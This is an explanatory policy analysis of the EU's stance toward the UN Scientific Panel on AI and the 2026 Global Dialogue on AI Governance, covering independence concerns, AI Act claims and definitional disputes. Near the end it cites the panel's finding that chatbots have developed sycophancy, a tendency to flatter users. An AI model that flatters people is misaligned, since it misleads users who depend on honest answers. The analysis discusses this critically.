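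The clearest benefits came from systems built for one task and placed in institutions that could use them. AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and this worked because a care network could treat patients afterwards. The economic evidence is mixed. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

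In security, the same AI ability helps both defenders and attackers. After Mozilla began using advanced models to find flaws in its Firefox browser, monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Attackers could use such models to find the flaws first. On harms to children, the members cite an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

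Governments therefore face what the members call an evidence dilemma. If they wait for solid evidence, they may act too late. More than 40 types of governance instrument already exist, but hardly anyone measures whether they work.

The report answers the EU's questions about evidence better than those about independence:

| EU question | Co-chairs' answer, 19 June | Preliminary report, 1 July |
|---|---|---|
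| How does the Panel manage conflicts of interest? | Continuing disclosure and limits on access | Members promise to take no instructions; no individual declarations |
| How does it settle and show disagreements? | Negotiation, with a right to record dissent | "Broad consensus"; no individual dissent recorded |
| How does it capture evidence from developing countries? | A diverse membership and attention to local languages | Admits a bias towards rich, English-speaking countries; includes cases from Africa and India |
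| Which gaps in the evidence matter most? | Research always lags behind the technology | Names seven, including effects on jobs and the risk of AI-assisted pandemics |
| Will it give equal attention to non-language, embodied and industrial AI? | No direct answer | No; general-purpose models are the main topic, with some material on specialised systems and robots |
| How will it point to a need for regulation? | By presenting evidence, without recommendations | No formal recommendations, but several statements about what is needed |

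In the last row, the panel's members came nearer to prescribing policy than Bengio had suggested. They write that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and that multi-stakeholder financing, including the Global Fund on AI proposed by the Secretary-General, "may help" poorer countries to pool computing power and talent. The EU had opposed such a fund in 2024, so its governments might well have removed that point if they had been able to edit the panel's text.

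The sharpest criticism of the report came a week after publication, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden. They pointed out that the Panel had published neither its members' declarations of interests nor a method for reaching conclusions when members disagreed, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. The researchers recommended publishing the declarations and setting up a standing committee that could require members to step aside.

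Bengio's account of the right to dissent answers part of this criticism, but an oral explanation is much weaker than written rules. The United Kingdom had asked at the June briefing whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair answered the question.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the members criticise companies for testing their own models but then rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This is fair, although a panel that can only synthesise existing research has little choice if nobody else has run the tests. A better remedy would be for the panel to state the source and strength of the evidence for each finding.

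The Panel's funding, some of which comes from EU governments, also raises a question about its independence. The Panel thanks four donors, without giving amounts or conditions: the governments of Germany, Spain and Japan, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Spain also co-led the negotiations and hosted the meeting in Madrid. There is no sign that Germany or Spain asked for anything in return, and the Panel needed other funding because the Assembly had created it without a new budget. But a developing country that wanted a formal channel for governments, and didn't get one, could reasonably ask what informal influence donors have. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling the contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

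The Panel is also closer to the UN than governments had intended. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for mandates and donors. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. As a partial safeguard, the staff who help draft the Panel's reports answer to the Panel on their content.

The EU continued to support the Panel. At the first Dialogue, days after the report came out, it said that discussions of AI would have to rest on a "credible, independent scientific baseline". The Panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, scheduled for New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

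## How did EU officials present the AI Act at the UN, and what did they ask of the Global Dialogue?

EU officials described the AI Act to the UN in most detail in 2023, when it was still a proposal. In 2026, when parts of the Act already applied, the EU's joint statements on the Global Dialogue no longer mentioned it. By then the EU was more concerned with the Dialogue itself, and wanted governments to develop common ways of checking AI systems and to treat human rights law as the minimum for every country's rules.

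### From an example for the Compact to experience to share

In its March 2023 contribution to the Compact, the European Union described the Commission's draft AI Act tier by tier: banned uses, high-risk systems, transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and voluntary codes of conduct for low-risk systems. The EU did not yet mention general-purpose models.

The EU expected the Global Digital Compact to reflect its "human-centric and balanced" approach to governing AI, so it was probably not asking the UN to copy the AI Act's four risk tiers.

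On 11 December 2023 the European Union called the AI Act "recently adopted", but negotiators had only reached a political deal three days earlier. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024, according to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The EU also said the Act moved towards policies that make AI complement human labour instead of replacing it. This overstates what the Act does. It regulates AI that employers use to hire or manage people, but nothing in it stops them from replacing those people with AI.

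Lambrinidis set out the European Union's priorities on 12 February 2024, when the Parliament had still not voted on the AI Act. He wanted the Compact to promote balanced regulation, "as exemplified by the new EU AI Act". This was the EU's most direct attempt to present the Act as a model. He also hoped the UN would promote "harmonised" approaches to regulating AI and data, a more ambitious goal than "interoperable" ones.

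By September 2025, EU officials had adopted a more modest tone. In the European Union's *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Braže said the EU was eager to keep sharing its experience of governing AI "through the AI Act and policy measures".

Viola did not name the AI Act when he spoke for the European Union in July 2026. He began with the opportunities and with European investment in supercomputers that would become "AI Factories and AI Gigafactories", and in more computing capacity through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which he did name. He said the EU was promoting an "AI-first approach" and wanted companies to build AI into their production. He then listed risks, including harm to children, attacks on power grids, the use of energy and water, and the replacement of artists and journalists whose work had trained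 the models. He mentioned the EU's "uniform risk-based AI rules" only after listing these risks.

The EU's emphasis had changed more than its principles. In 2023 it already called its approach "pro-innovation" and argued that people would accept AI only if they trusted it. Viola made the same argument when he said there would be "no adoption without trust in the technology".

Viola may have kept silent about the Act because the EU was delaying its main obligations, which would have made it awkward to recommend. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the EU finalised the package in summer 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months. American pressure is another possible reason. The EU had recently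 joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and may not have wanted to advertise rules that American companies dislike. Both explanations are guesses, because Tanner and colleagues don't connect either event with Viola's wording.

Other European officials in Geneva did talk about the AI Act. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, praised it as the first comprehensive AI law and said it had just been expanded to ban sexual deepfakes, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. Leonardo Cervera Navas of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, spoke the next day. He compared AI to fire, which people learned to handle with care and never leave unattended, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, also an automatic transcript. He said that under the Act, riskier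 systems need more care and supervision.

### Two claims about EU law

Viola told the Dialogue that EU legislation "only intervenes where the risk is too high or unacceptable". That fairly describes the bans and the high-risk rules, and most AI systems face no new obligations. But the Act also has transparency duties that don't depend on a system being high-risk. For example, a chatbot that suggests recipes must make clear that it is a machine, unless this is obvious. The EU had listed these duties separately in 2023.

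He also left out the rules on general-purpose models, some of which apply whether or not a model poses a systemic risk. The omission was strange, because Viola had just spoken about the rapid progress of frontier AI, and his department enforces the rules that apply to it. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to help with this part of the Act, according to its *AI Scientific Panel*.

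Barbotte made the second claim on 14 May 2026, telling a preparatory meeting in New York on behalf of the European Union that trust "cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone". Yet under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess their own systems against the requirements for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and education, and no outside body has to approve the systems before they go on sale. The main exceptions are some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need outside certification under other EU laws.

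Without the word "alone", the EU would be contradicting itself. Providers must document their systems and design them so they can keep logs, and national authorities can demand the documents and investigate. That gives authorities the "ability to independently assess systems" that Barbotte called for. They will probably examine only a small share of systems, though, so trust in the rest will depend mainly on the provider's own work. The EU has practical reasons for this design, since outside certification is expensive and needs scarce expertise. But a country that followed Barbotte's advice closely might have more outside checking than the EU does.

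### What the EU wanted from the Dialogue

The EU's first detailed requests were about the format. On 8 April 2026 it complained that plenary sessions took up more than one of the two days in the draft programme, and said it wanted more time for discussions with companies, researchers and civil society. It also objected to overlapping sessions on interoperability on the first day, asked for specific attention to child safety, and promised a written submission by the end of the month.

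In her May statement, Barbotte called for interoperability to be one of the Dialogue's main objectives, so that companies could not escape strict rules by moving to countries with weak ones. Governments would make different choices, but these would build on "a baseline of shared binding principles and guardrails", above all international human rights law.

This baseline is attractive because governments would not have to negotiate it from nothing. However, not all of them have accepted the same treaties. China has not ratified the main covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Human rights law is also too general to specify how to test a hiring system for discrimination. The EU's partial answer was to develop shared audit methods, certification and evaluation for high-risk systems, which Barbotte called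 a "concrete and high-value output" for the Dialogue.

The EU also had reservations about the Dialogue's fourth theme, which grouped human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. Barbotte argued that human rights are binding obligations, whereas the other three are mostly procedures that help to enforce them. The distinction matters because a company could keep perfect records of a system that discriminates. But the EU had been less strict about this distinction five weeks earlier, when the title it suggested for the theme put human rights next to an "accountable, transparent and human-centric approach".

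Barbotte asked for explicit attention to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. She said existing frameworks did not yet adequately address the accountability and control problems these systems raise, and she made no exception for the AI Act.

The EU had moved towards the G77 on development, though mainly in its language. In 2024 it had refused an intergovernmental framework for data. Barbotte now described unequal control over data as a root of inequality in AI, and wanted the Dialogue to explore how developing countries could build "sovereign capacity across the full AI stack", from infrastructure to applications. But she did not offer money or propose negotiated rules.

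The EU's ideas about follow-up became more realistic between the two statements. In April it wanted a mechanism to track whether governments carried out "agreed principles" at home. But governments do not negotiate the Dialogue's conclusions, so there would be no agreed principles to track. In May Barbotte suggested informal, participant-run groups that would continue the discussions until the next Dialogue. She also wanted the co-chairs' summary to record disagreements, identify gaps in international rules and recommend an agenda for the months between Dialogues.

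### What happened in Geneva

Over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations took part in the Dialogue, according to CADE.

Much of what the EU had objected to remained in the programme. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists just over five hours of plenary sessions on the first day, including two with the same title, about "inclusive and interoperable approaches". The governments' plenary was due to resume for another hour and a half the next afternoon. Each minister had three minutes to speak before the microphone went off.

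The thematic sessions were closer to the EU's wishes. In the interoperability session, the organisers alternated between governments and other speakers, and gave the audience four minutes to discuss priorities with a stranger. But access was still unequal. A panel member read out the remarks of Geetha Raju, of the Centre for Responsible AI in India, because Raju could not get a visa in time.

The United Nations published the human rights theme under the same title as in the co-chairs' draft, which IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces.

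The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified afterwards: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for international cooperation. The table compares the EU's requests with the programme, the discussions and these four areas.

| EU request | Result in Geneva |
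|---|---|
| Less plenary time | Over six and a half hours of plenary scheduled across the two days |
| No overlapping sessions on interoperability | Two plenary segments with the same title on the first day |
| Interoperability based on binding human rights law | Convergence on "interoperable approaches" and on respect for human rights, but not on a binding baseline |
| Shared audit methods | Support from several speakers; not among the areas of convergence |
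| Human rights kept apart from technical safeguards | Still one theme |
| Attention to children | Named in the areas of convergence |
| Attention to agentic AI | Discussed; not named in the areas of convergence |
| A follow-up mechanism | A second Dialogue in May 2027; no tracking mechanism in the areas of convergence |

Child safety was the EU's clearest success, but many others also pushed for it. Guterres proposed a pledge in his opening speech under which companies would test AI for safety before children could use it, and France promoted a similar G7 initiative.

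Guterres also supported shared audit methods, calling for common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, proposed that countries agree on terminology, comparable risk categories and incident reporting before the 2027 Dialogue, and work towards recognising each other's audits. She wanted AI agents to have verifiable identities and permissions that people could revoke.

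This will be hard to do. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said his firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rules, but the AI made mistakes even where the rules used the same words. He said "transparency" in an ISO standard means that a model can be explained, while under the AI Act it means providing evidence such as system logs. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said no two regulators define "high-risk" in the same way.

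### How the United States, China and the G77 responded

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser on science and technology. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Viola had also argued for adoption and growth, but he presented regulation as a way to achieve them.

The G77 and China did not mention the AI Act in the plenary. Uruguay, speaking for the group, said that AI was "first and foremost a development issue". It asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary financing and enough "policy space" for developing countries to make their own choices. The consultations before the Dialogue had been similarly divided, with governments the only group to rank capacity-building first and most others putting safety first.

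China's industry minister said all countries had an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it. He promoted Chinese open-source models, which cost less to adopt, and wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance. China also worked through a group of friends on capacity-building, and Zambia spoke on the group's behalf. The group wanted countries to be free to choose their own path, but also said AI developers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products. The EU would find it hard to disagree with this, since the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe.

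The sharpest difference was over how similar national rules should be. Cervera Navas compared AI to civil aviation, in which the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York, and wanted some basic safety and ethical rules for AI to apply everywhere. Brazil, without naming him, replied in effect that interoperability "must not be confused with regulatory uniformity". It defended the right of states to regulate according to their own priorities and did not want developing countries to be "merely rule takers".

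Aviation shows what common rules can achieve, but governments negotiated those rules together and could learn from decades of accident investigations. AI has no comparable system for sharing incidents across borders. Brazil's argument also resembles the EU's insistence on regulatory autonomy over data. The EU's joint statements avoided this difficulty better than Cervera Navas did, because they asked for a common minimum and accepted that countries would differ above it.

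### The dispute over the definition of AI

Common rules also depend on what counts as AI. The UN Panel's definition is close to the one in the AI Act, and both contain wording from the OECD's 2023 definition. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from these texts:

| Definition | Where objectives come from | How it treats autonomy |
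|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems vary in it |
| AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

The Panel describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio objects that this makes AI sound like an independent being, an idea that governments without their own experts may copy into policy. His example is the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users. In his view, companies strengthened this tendency through training and then released the product, so a regulator should look at the companies' decisions.

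He is right that a vague subject can hide which company is responsible. But there is a good reason not to limit AI to systems with "human-defined" objectives. Developers don't write down everything a model learns to pursue in training, so a company could claim that a harmful system fell outside the law because nobody had chosen its objective. The AI Act avoids this problem by defining AI broadly and placing duties on the companies that provide or use it.

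The Panel also said more about people than its definition suggests. Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, and the leader of its human rights group repeated this finding to the Dialogue. The Panel could answer most of his objection by adding to its definition that people design, train and release these systems.
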